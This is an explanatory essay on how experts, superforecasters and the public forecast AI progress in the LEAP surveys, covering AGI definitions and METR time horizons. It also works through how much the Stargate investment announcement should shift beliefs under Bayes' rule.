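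Wherever possible, the institute settles questions with outside data, such as official employment statistics. If the data don't exist, it plans to ask panellists for their best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. It settles some of the broadest questions, including whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, by asking the panel to vote. A vote gives a definite result, which lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. But the result depends on who is voting. Panellists forecasting a vote due in 2030 read that 40% of the panel were computer scientists and 10% were economists. By the end of the third survey, the shares were about 22% and 20%.

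### Eight-hour tasks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the main results of the eighth survey, or Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In two of the questions, panellists forecast how long METR's longest time horizon at 80% success would be at the end of 2026 and when it would reach eight hours. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The 80% horizon is shorter than the more widely quoted 50% horizon. The last column of the table shows how slowly the 80% horizon would have to double for both of a group's median answers to be right.

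| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours | Implied doubling time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2.4 to 3.2 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

Three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already higher than the public's median forecast for December and nearly as high as the other two median forecasts.

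The forecasts for the end of 2026 were reasonable extensions of the trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. The later dates are much harder to reconcile with that rate. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours around September 2027, about three years before the experts' median date and about ten years before the public's. The experts' nearly straight-line forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro had the same problem.

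Panellists might have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as companies running short of money or electricity. METR might also be unable to measure such a long horizon. A model that succeeds on eight-hour tasks 80% of the time would probably have a 50% horizon above 16 hours, and METR already considers estimates in that range unreliable. But a slowdown from seven months to about three years per doubling would be very large, and it would have to begin almost immediately. It seems more likely that many panellists extended the trend when asked about a deadline eight months away, but relied on a general sense of how long big advances take when asked to name a year.

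### What "AGI by 2050" means

For its AGI question, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it does. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks that professional does.

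The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

It would be easy to read this as a forecast that AGI is as likely as not by 2050, but that leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century:

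0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The experts' answers therefore imply about a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers, but the difference of about seven years comes entirely from splitting the question in two.

The institute isn't entirely consistent about the definition either. A footnote to its post describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher standard of performance but doesn't require success in every occupation. A panellist could reasonably give different dates for the two definitions.

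### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Forecasts can shift by decades depending on how the milestone is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the AI Impacts project, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap is therefore very hard to explain by anything respondents believed about the technology. The 2047 median was also 13 years earlier than the one from the survey a year before, so these forecasts can change quickly.

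Forecasts also depend on who is asked. The AI Digest respondents' median date was 2030 for almost the same event that the researchers AI Impacts surveyed expected in 2047. Some of the 17-year gap may reflect progress between the two surveys, but much of it is probably because people who subscribe to a newsletter about AI trends tend to expect faster progress.

The median LEAP expert's date for AGI is 2050, three years later than AI Impacts' 2047, even before allowing for the chance that AGI never arrives this century. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier. Some of its other conditions push the date back, including the limit on cost and the need for a majority of the panel to agree. Even so, it is surprising that experts in 2026, after three years of rapid progress, gave a later date for what is in most ways an easier achievement. The definitions don't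 fully explain the gap, so the two groups must also differ in what they expect.

The AI Futures Project forecasts yet another event, a sharp acceleration in AI research. After grading its scenario in February 2026, it expected this to happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Someone could agree with that and still expect LEAP's version of AGI to take longer, since the full range of non-physical occupations includes a lot of work unrelated to AI research. But it would be hard to accept those dates and put LEAP's version twenty years later, so most of this disagreement is real.

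Comparisons with company leaders have the same problem. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. But in August 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected what could "reasonably" be called AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five, according to quotations the Forecasting Research Institute collected. That puts it in 2030 at the earliest. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of a person, without any criteria for cost or occupations.

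Experts still disagree a lot when they answer the same question. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. For instance, when experts forecast the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, a quarter had medians of 9% or less and another quarter had medians of 30% or more. An expert's field explains very little of this disagreement. If economists are more sceptical as a group than people in the AI industry, the difference is too small to detect reliably in a panel of this size.

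### Nine months of changing expectations

The institute asked the panel in summer 2025 and again in Wave 8 how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, so the answers show how the same people's expectations changed. The question used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

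| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts the most and closed about half the gap between themselves and the experts, while the public fell further behind. The superforecasters' most common choice for the likeliest outcome was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" by spring 2026. They now also expect slightly earlier dates than the experts do, at least for the eight-hour horizon and AGI. In the 2022 tournament they were more cautious about AI than the experts.

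Experts' forecasts have shifted, but only modestly. Their average probability for Level 9 or above was 32% in 2025 and 35% in 2026, although the people answering weren't exactly the same. Among panellists who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and nearly three-quarters stayed within one level of their first forecast. The averages rose because slightly more people moved up than down.

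It is also impossible to say whether the panellists were right to move from 7.86 to 8.06, because the institute considers the answer inherently subjective and will never resolve the question. An upward revision doesn't show that the earlier forecast was biased. Good forecasters change their minds when they see new evidence, and in any nine months the evidence may point mostly one way.

### When a share of votes became a probability

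The institute behind LEAP originally reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It has since corrected this, because it hadn't asked the experts for a probability.

In its first survey, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can handle nearly all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no human freelance programmer can outperform it, and it can write a prize-winning novel or finish years of research within months. The institute then asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for AI's capabilities. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose rapid and 28% to choose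 slow.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that a share of votes is a different quantity from a probability, in the same way that a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to do so if it doesn't, because some people will be easily impressed. The average share she should expect is:

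(0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 26%

Under the same assumptions about voting, an expected share of 23% would correspond to only a 16% chance of rapid progress. The 16% depends on those assumptions, so nobody can work out the experts' probabilities from the published figures.

The problem is worse if panellists misread the question, and at least one superforecaster has admitted that he did. The scenarios fill more than two pages, with no reminder at the end of what to forecast. Anyone who wrote down their own probability of rapid progress gave a number that fits the report's original wording but not the question. If most panellists did that, the original wording was more accurate than the correction. We don't know how many did, so titotal thinks the result will always need a caveat.

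The institute changed its paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It also corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, but copies of the original wording are still online. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the paper, defended asking about votes by saying that the institute can score them, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. He also argued that the panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than any one expert's, and that the paper's five main findings don't depend on this question. He seems to be right about the findings. But the question mixes an expert's opinion of the technology with her opinion of the panel, and readers usually want the first. To get that, titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of each scenario and then adding a question about votes that can be scored, though this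 would have made the survey longer.

Another complaint is that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress, such as robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. A commenter under titotal's post notes that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Both forecasts could be right, because Metaculus set a stricter standard. But someone who expects hardly any progress still has to choose "slow" as the closest match. Other panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. People who disagree that much about what AI can do today could choose the same scenario for 2030 while expecting very different amounts of progress.

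The dispute also matters for later surveys, because the institute now asks what would follow from slow or rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Readers need the probability of each scenario to turn these figures into an overall forecast, and they can't get those probabilities from the 2025 question.

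These conditional forecasts also show that experts who imagine the same technology as some AI leaders don't necessarily predict the same enormous economic effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert expects that rapid progress would bring growth of 5% a year in advanced economies in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The same expert sees only a one-in-ten chance of 10% growth or more, even though AI in that scenario would have matched or surpassed the best human workers twenty years earlier. Someone who doubts that AI will transform the economy may therefore still accept forecasts that its capabilities will advance quickly.

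### What the public knows, expects and worries about

Surveys of the public measure at least three things that people often confuse: what respondents know about current AI, what they expect from future AI, and how they feel about it. Someone can worry about AI without thinking it is improving quickly, or expect fast progress without knowing what today's models can do.

Some evidence suggests that people don't always recognise the AI they use. Murphy and colleagues cite one American survey in which fewer than half of respondents said they used AI products, and another in which 99% used something that relies on AI, such as a navigation app or a streaming service, in a typical week. These surveys don't measure whether people know how well the best models can program or do mathematics. To measure that, researchers would have to ask people whether current systems can do particular tasks and compare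 the answers with test results. The public's forecasts of future AI aren't enough, since a low forecast may come from underestimating today's systems or from expecting progress to slow.

The public generally expects less AI progress than experts do. Across LEAP's first three surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's median forecast showed less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. In summer 2025, the public expected the best FrontierMath score to rise from the survey's baseline of 19% to 50% by the end of 2030, while the experts expected it to reach 75%. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, about 70% of the way from the baseline to the public's forecast and 39% of the way to the experts', with five years left.

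The expectations of individual experts and members of the public overlap a great deal, more than these figures suggest. Murphy and colleagues found that a randomly chosen expert is only modestly more likely to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public, so you can infer little about what someone expects from the fact that they are an expert.

In Wave 8, 42% of the public thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Only 37% of the public thought AI would improve people's ability to make difficult decisions, and slightly more thought AI would worsen it. About two-thirds of both experts and the public thought people would become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

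But the public considers specific AI disasters less likely than experts do, so it is not simply more afraid of AI. In Wave 9, from May and June 2026, the institute asked for the probability that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median was 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The simplest explanation is that the public expects AI to do less, for good or ill, and is less pleased about the everyday effects it does expect. Widespread worry in a poll is therefore poor evidence that people expect rapid progress.

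Many opinion polls can't help with calibration because they don't ask for forecasts that can be checked. According to Murphy and colleagues, the Pew Research Center asks Americans what they think AI's impact will be over the next twenty years, but not about measurable outcomes. LEAP's questions to the public are easier to check, but the institute's reports on Waves 8 to 10 don't score the public's forecasts, and most of the questions they describe are still open. Members of the public did much worse than the participants in the 2022 tournament, but that result covers 38 questions on many subjects. There is still no scored record of how well the public forecasts AI capabilities.

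### Does accuracy about next year carry over to AGI?

No one has a track record on AGI dates, so the only available evidence for choosing between an expert who expects AGI in 2032 and one who expects it in 2060 is their accuracy on shorter-term questions, such as next year's benchmark scores. LEAP asks about both the near and the distant future because its designers hope to identify the most accurate forecasters and see what those people expect in the long run.

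Some of the skill may carry over to long-range forecasts. Superforecasters stayed unusually accurate over several years of geopolitical tournaments, so forecasting ability is more than luck. Reading the resolution rule carefully, looking up past cases and admitting uncertainty help at any range. Short-run errors can also expose a mistaken view of how AI works. Someone certain that language models are about to stop improving will make wrong forecasts within a year or two, and should then have less confidence in any distant AGI date that depends on the same belief.

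You can forecast next year's score well without having any view about AGI, just by extending the trend twelve months. In Wave 8, the three groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were all within half an hour of one another, but their dates for an eight-hour horizon ranged from 2028 to 2037. METR's measurement in December will therefore be almost no help in judging which group is right about the later date. Among the AI Digest respondents, too, those with later dates for human-level AI forecast benchmark scores just as well as those with earlier ones.

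AGI forecasts also depend on whether AI systems that score well on benchmarks will work reliably in every office job, whether companies can afford to keep scaling up, and how much AI will speed up its own development. Benchmarks can't settle these questions, and even an excellent record of predicting scores isn't direct evidence of good judgement about them.

Studies have found little link between people's forecasting accuracy and their long-run views. The correlations in the 2022 tournament were near zero, so its most accurate forecasters did not share one view of long-run risk. Murphy and colleagues also found only weak correlations between accuracy and expected AI outcomes among the members of LEAP's public whose accuracy they knew from earlier studies. These ranged from −0.2 to 0.27, depending on the question. More accurate people tended to expect less progress in applications such as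 self-driving taxis and drug discovery, but more investment in AI and more people using it for companionship.

Short-run accuracy may still be informative, since the tournament result concerns views about risk, and someone can expect AGI soon without expecting a disaster. A correlation is also hard to detect when the people being compared have similar scores on only 38 questions, few of them about AI. The result does rule out the popular argument that everyone should adopt the best forecasters' view of long-run risk, because on this evidence those forecasters disagree with one another about as much as everyone else does.

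Accuracy should carry over best from questions that people with early and late AGI dates answer differently, such as when AI will reach an eight-hour horizon. If that happens in 2027, people whose median for it was 2037 will have misjudged the speed of a process that their AGI date also depends on, and they should probably move that date earlier. If the horizon is still at five hours in 2030, people who expect AGI around then should move their date later. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the tournament questions that resolve in 2030 to see whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead view long-run risk differently from those who don't.

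## How far an investment announcement should move a belief

News of a very large investment should usually move a forecast of AI progress by a few percentage points at most. When OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025, anyone who had followed the industry through 2024 already knew most of the plan. The main new information was the total amount, which was also the least reliable part. People drew opposite conclusions from the same news, largely because they had expected different things.

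### Bayes' rule and expected news

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the news is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If companies about to double their spending are twice as likely to hold a press conference as companies that aren't, the ratio is 2, and a press conference doubles the odds that the company is about to double its spending. If both kinds of company are equally likely to hold one, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however impressive it was.

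Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a cloud company will double its data-centre spending next year. They think there is a 95% chance of a big announcement if spending will double, and an 80% chance if it won't, because companies often make big announcements anyway. The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2, so an announcement should raise their probability from 50% to about 54%. If there is no big announcement, the ratio is 5/20, or 0.25, and their probability should fall to 20%.

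Before the news, this person thought an announcement had an 87.5% chance. If you weight the two beliefs they might end up with by how likely each one is, the average is the belief they started with:

(0.875 × 54.3%) + (0.125 × 20%) = 50%

This always happens when someone follows Bayes' rule. According to *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, by Nesov, Ruby and colleagues, probability theory implies that merely expecting evidence shouldn't change a belief. Today's belief must therefore equal the average of the beliefs a person might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. This means the possible rise times its probability has to equal the possible fall times its probability. In the example, a rise of 4.3 points with a probability of 0.875 balances a fall of 30 points with a probability of 0.125.

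It follows that expected news can't raise a belief by much. The chance that a hypothesis is true and the announcement also happens can't be greater than the chance that the hypothesis is true. Dividing both by the probability of the announcement gives an upper limit:

probability after the announcement ≤ probability before it / probability of the announcement

Someone who was 90% sure that an announcement was coming can therefore raise a belief from 15% to at most 16.7% when it arrives. If they raise it to 30%, either they weren't 90% sure or they have overreacted.

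Very surprising news may still be uninformative. Few people would have guessed that OpenAI would launch a data-centre plan at the White House with the head of a Japanese investment company. But if such a launch was equally unlikely whether or not the partners would go on to spend the money, it is not evidence about whether they will.

The absence of news is easier to overlook. *In 2024, will OpenAI/Microsoft confirm plans to build a supercomputer* was a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. It followed press reports that the two companies were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate. One commenter put the chance of confirmation that year at about 70% and another at 30%. Neither company confirmed the plans by the end of the year, and the question resolved No.

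Both commenters should then have become less confident that the project was real, but by different amounts. Suppose each began 50% confident that it was real, and thought confirmation in 2024 was about twice as likely if it was. The first commenter's 70% could come from a 90% chance of confirmation if the project was real and 50% if it wasn't, and the second's 30% from chances of 40% and 20%. By New Year's Day the first should have fallen to 17% and the second only to 43%. Three weeks later OpenAI announced a project with that name, which would have been enough for a Yes. The first commenter would then have had good reason to revise sharply upward. A third person who had expected the announcement all along, and hadn't lowered their belief when 2024 ended without it, had in effect already included it in their belief.

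Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, disputes the general principle and argues that it can be rational to predict which way your own beliefs will move. In the discussion of *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply to him, one participant asks why anyone would refuse to sell a bet for 49 cents if they expected to value it at less immediately afterwards. That seems a good objection, at least for investment news. A person who expects next year's announcements to make them more confident about AI progress should ask why they aren't more confident now. Their beliefs may still move the same way several times in a row, as long as they couldn't have predicted the direction.

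### What was new about Stargate

In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (OpenAI, 21 January 2025), OpenAI and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, described a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. They said they would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, became chairman.

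The January announcement committed the partners to less than the headlines suggested. "Intends" leaves room for them to raise less money than they hope. "Immediately" describes when they would begin spending the $100 billion, so some of the spending could come after 2025. OpenAI and SoftBank also wrote that they were still finalising "definitive agreements". The announcement gave no figure for gigawatts, but months later OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* called the January plan a "commitment" to invest $500 billion in 10 gigawatts of capacity, and said the company had over 5 gigawatts under development.

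People could have learned about much of the plan in 2024. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) summarised a March story from the technology news site The Information. According to the story, the companies were planning a series of supercomputers in five phases, ending with one called Stargate that would launch in 2028 and could cost $100 billion. Microsoft would probably pay. The whole plan could cost more than $115 billion, over three times what Microsoft had spent on servers, buildings and other equipment in the previous year.

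The first site was also public knowledge. In July 2024 Crusoe (2024), a data centre builder, announced that it was building a 200-megawatt data centre near Abilene, Texas, with plans to expand it to 1.2 gigawatts. It expected to switch on the power in 2025. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe confirms plans for 200MW AI data center in Texas* cited a report that Oracle would lease the site and supply computing power from it to Microsoft, for OpenAI to use. Construction had been under way for about seven months by the time of the White House event, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*. Stargate changed the contracts linking the site to OpenAI, but OpenAI remained the intended user.

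Microsoft was also spending on a scale similar to Stargate's. On 3 January 2025, it said in *The golden opportunity for American AI* that it was on track to invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in its current financial year, more than half of it in the United States. That year had begun in July 2024, as Techzine's *Microsoft commits 80 billion to build AI datacenters* points out, so Microsoft had already spent part of the money. At a constant $80 billion a year, Microsoft would spend $320 billion in four years, compared with $500 billion, or $125 billion a year, for Stargate.

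Finally, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* had described in August 2024 what such sums could buy. The compute used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, around 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI examined the supply of electricity, chips and data, and the delays in moving information between chips. It concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible on a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. It cited the rumoured Stargate as a sign that companies were preparing for it.

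However, Epoch AI mainly asked whether developers could build at that scale. It briefly discussed whether they would be willing to pay for it, but didn't analyze this fully. Someone who had read the report in 2024 should have found the $500 billion plan physically plausible, but could still have learned something from the announcement about whether anyone would try to fund it.

With all this known, fairly little in the Stargate announcement differed from what people already expected. The initial $100 billion was about the size of the project in the 2024 reports, so most of the surprise in the total came from the other $400 billion, which was also the vaguest part. SoftBank had also replaced Microsoft as the main source of finance. Microsoft, which had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, now had only a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go to a rival if Microsoft couldn't meet its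 needs (Fortune, 2025).

### Whether the partners had the money

Within hours, people were arguing publicly about whether Stargate's partners could pay for it. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, claimed that they didn't have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk he was wrong and invited him to visit the site already under construction. When an interviewer asked Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, about Stargate's funding, he said only that he could cover his own $80 billion. *Stargate AI-1*, by the blogger thezvi, collects these exchanges and much of the other early reaction.

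Two days after the announcement, Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) judged in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* that both men were partly right, because SoftBank had nowhere near enough money for the full project but the first cluster in Texas was real. They thought that only the first phase was certain and that it made up only part of the $100 billion.

Neither man's argument is strong evidence about the $500 billion. Crusoe had started building at Abilene seven months earlier, so Musk would have had a site to visit whether or not the rest of the money came. Musk's claim, if true, is weak evidence against the full investment happening. A group planning to spend $500 billion over four years would normally start without all of it and expect to borrow, bring in partners and use income from the early sites to finance later ones. A small amount of secured funding was therefore likely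 even if the plan was going to succeed, though somewhat more likely if it wasn't.

The sums reported soon afterwards were also small compared with the $500 billion announced. Bloomberg's *Is Trump's $500 Billion Stargate Venture Reality or Hype?* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that SoftBank had committed $15 billion to Stargate (3% of the total) and was in talks to invest up to $25 billion in OpenAI. An unnamed source in thezvi's collection said the partners had not worked out the structure or the financing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, complained that it wasn't clear how much money was involved or how much the partners had committed. Like Musk, he competes with OpenAI, so he also had a reason to doubt its plans in public. But the partners could easily have answered him by publishing the committed amount, and Bloomberg still couldn't establish where the money would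 come from.

### A worked update

To turn this into numbers, take the hypothesis that Stargate's backers will spend $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI within four years. Shortly after the announcement, traders in another Manifold market gave this about a 27% chance. The question only made sense once there was a plan, so the market can't show what people believed beforehand. Purely as an illustration, suppose that someone would have given OpenAI and whichever partners it found a 15% chance of spending that much. To move from 15% to the market's figure, they would need this likelihood ratio:

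Odds before: 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.176

Odds after: 0.27 / 0.73 ≈ 0.370

Likelihood ratio: 0.370 / 0.176 ≈ 2.1

The next table shows how other ratios would change the same 15%. The last column uses the upper limit from earlier to show the highest probability the person could have assigned to the announcement beforehand and still justifiably hold the new belief.

| Likelihood ratio | Probability after the announcement | Highest possible prior chance of the announcement |
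|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 100% |
| 2.1 | 27% | 56% |
| 3 | 35% | 43% |
| 10 | 64% | 24% |

A likelihood ratio of around 2 or 3 seems reasonable, meaning that the partners were two or three times as likely to announce $500 billion if they were going to spend it as if they were going to fall short. A ratio of 1 is probably too cynical, since a group with no hope of raising the money would risk some embarrassment by announcing it. A ratio of 10 is hard to believe for a plan with so little secured funding. The estimate is a judgement about these particular companies, because there are too few earlier announcements of this size to base it on.

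The ratio of 2.1 also depends heavily on the invented prior. If the person had started at 5%, moving to 27% would take a ratio of 7. If they had started at 25%, it would take only 1.1. Two people who both agree with the market today could therefore have very different views of how informative the announcement was.

All of this concerns a belief about spending, and a belief about AI progress should move much less. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress by 2030, however they define it, has a 40% chance if Stargate's backers spend the full $500 billion and a 30% chance if they don't. Before the announcement, their overall probability of rapid progress is:

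(0.15 × 40%) + (0.85 × 30%) = 31.5%

After it, the same calculation with 27% in place of 15% gives:

(0.27 × 40%) + (0.73 × 30%) = 32.7%

The 12-point rise in the spending forecast raises the progress forecast by 1.2 points. Even the likelihood ratio of 10 would add only about five points. The change in the progress forecast equals the change in the spending forecast multiplied by the gap between the two conditional forecasts, which here is ten points. Someone who thinks spending matters far more to progress could make the gap 30 points, and their forecast would rise by 3.6 points at the ratio of 2.1. To justify a bigger rise, they would need to think that the spending almost guarantees fast progress or that the announcement is evidence about progress in some other way.

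People can also easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose someone treated Microsoft's $80 billion, Stargate, and Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion, announced the same week as Stargate according to Bloomberg, as three separate reasons to expect an AI boom. If they gave each a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplied the ratios, they would raise a 15% belief to 59%. But all three companies were responding to the same demand for AI and to one another. After hearing Microsoft's figure, a person should have expected large figures from its rivals, so the later ratios should have been closer to 1. Additional articles about the same announcement should move the belief even less.

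The second large piece of news in January 2025 was the release of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed could compete with OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg notes that this might mean future AI needs less computing power than people had assumed. Someone who compared their forecasts from the start and end of the month would therefore have measured their response to both events together.

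### More computing power, or a sign of what insiders think

A person could expect faster progress after an announcement like Stargate for two reasons. The plan may lead to more computing power than there would otherwise have been, or it may be a sign that well-informed people have seen something that makes them confident in AI. Either reason can apply without the other. For example, a plan that only renames existing projects adds no chips but might still reflect its backers' confidence, and a government could pay for a huge data centre without knowing anything special about AI.

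The plan's effect depends on what would have happened without it. thezvi considered $500 billion a lot if the partners really spend it and wouldn't have spent it anyway, but he thought investments on that scale were already happening. Janus Henderson's *Stargate AI* (2025), an asset manager's note to clients, called Stargate clearly positive for AI infrastructure but said it was unclear how much of the capacity was new and how much companies would have built anyway.

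An investment plan can add much less spending than the headline figure. For example, suppose the partners' expected spending is $200 billion of the $500 billion. If OpenAI would have obtained three-quarters of that through Microsoft or someone else, the plan adds $50 billion over four years, or $12.5 billion a year. That is still a large sum, but it is about a sixth of what Microsoft alone was spending each year.

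Some of that $50 billion might also go on outbidding other buyers. In 2024 Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit on the growth of training runs, followed by the capacity to manufacture chips. When either is scarce, new spending partly changes who gets it. The same applies to sites. The developer planned an extension of the Abilene campus for OpenAI and Oracle, but by July 2026 it belonged to Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. The world's stock of computing power will still grow if Microsoft finishes the extension.

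The strongest argument for a causal effect concerns permission to build. Donald Trump offered to help through emergency declarations, and he had already signed orders that exempted power plants and transmission lines from some environmental reviews. thezvi thinks Trump's victory made a substantial difference to the project, because demand and money were largely in place before the election but permission wasn't. If he's right, the change in policy is the main reason to update, and it would help every company that wants to build, including those that weren't at the White House.

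An investment announcement is evidence of private confidence only to the extent that less confident people would have been less likely to make it. Suppose insiders with strong private evidence about AI had a 90% chance of announcing something like Stargate, and insiders without it had a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a 50% belief that the insiders had such evidence to 60%.

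The 60% may even be too low, because the partners had good reasons to announce a large number whatever they believed. SoftBank's shares rose more than 10% and Oracle's more than 8%, adding $40 billion to their combined value, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Eliot Brown and colleagues that JL (2025) reposted in *How the Stargate's $500 Billion Already Means Greater Returns For AI Investing*. SoftBank also still had to raise most of the money, and it is easier to find lenders and partners for a well-known project.

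The rise in Oracle's shares shows that something surprised investors, but it may not have been the total amount of computing power. Oracle was gaining business that might otherwise have gone through Microsoft, so its shares could rise even if OpenAI ended up with as many chips as before.

Politics probably affected both the date of the Stargate announcement and the dollar figure. According to S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025), OpenAI chose the second day of the new administration and took full advantage of the publicity. At the event, Son told Trump that he had promised $100 billion the month before, that Trump had told him to go for $200 billion, and that he was now back with $500 billion. Son's estimate of the computing power OpenAI needed probably had not risen fivefold in a month. If his story is roughly right, part of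 the figure was a response to the president's encouragement.

The Christian Science Monitor's *What is Stargate, the $500 billion Trump-supported AI investment project?* reports that Son had also promised to invest $50 billion in the United States before Trump's first term, and that this included a large stake in WeWork, the office-sharing company that later ran into trouble. A very large bet is weaker evidence when it comes from an investor who often makes them than when it comes from a cautious one.

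Money that someone will lose if they are wrong is better evidence than a stated intention. SoftBank's reported $15 billion therefore deserves more weight than the other $485 billion, even though it attracted far less attention. Decisions not to invest are also evidence. That would include Microsoft's, if it had the chance to fund the expansion and declined, because it was OpenAI's largest investor and knew the company's technology and finances well.

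### Three readings of the same news

Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI's Stargate may be tech's biggest gamble ever*, treated the plan as a large step up. She contrasted it with cloud computing, where technology companies had invested tens of billions of dollars over more than a decade and had a clear business case. She argued that nobody knew how to make money from AI on Stargate's scale and that the risk was far more concentrated than in the dot-com boom. Janus Henderson also saw a step up and expected a "reacceleration" of spending on AI computing. However, Goldman's reading doesn't imply faster progress. She quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thinks the technology's potential is vastly overstated and the country will be left paying for a huge overinvestment.

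Others thought people should have expected Stargate. In posts that thezvi collected, Haydn Belfield, who works on AI policy, called it "a remarkable step" but compared it with Microsoft's $80 billion for a single year. When someone replied that Microsoft's spending was also extraordinary, Belfield agreed. He saw Stargate as part of a historic build-out by many companies, like the railways, rather than a unique national effort like the Manhattan Project. Yusuf Mahmood argued that the plan "shouldn't have been that surprising", because $500 billion by 2029 was consistent with Epoch AI's work on scaling to 2030.

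Mahmood is right about the scale, but Epoch AI had estimated what the industry could build by 2030, not how likely a particular company was to pay for it. His argument therefore better supports the claim that some company would announce a plan of this size than the claim that OpenAI would do so in January 2025. The first claim matters more for forecasts of AI progress as a whole. Epoch AI's outlook changed little afterwards, and in its 2025 follow-up, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, it still expected the leading models of 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars.

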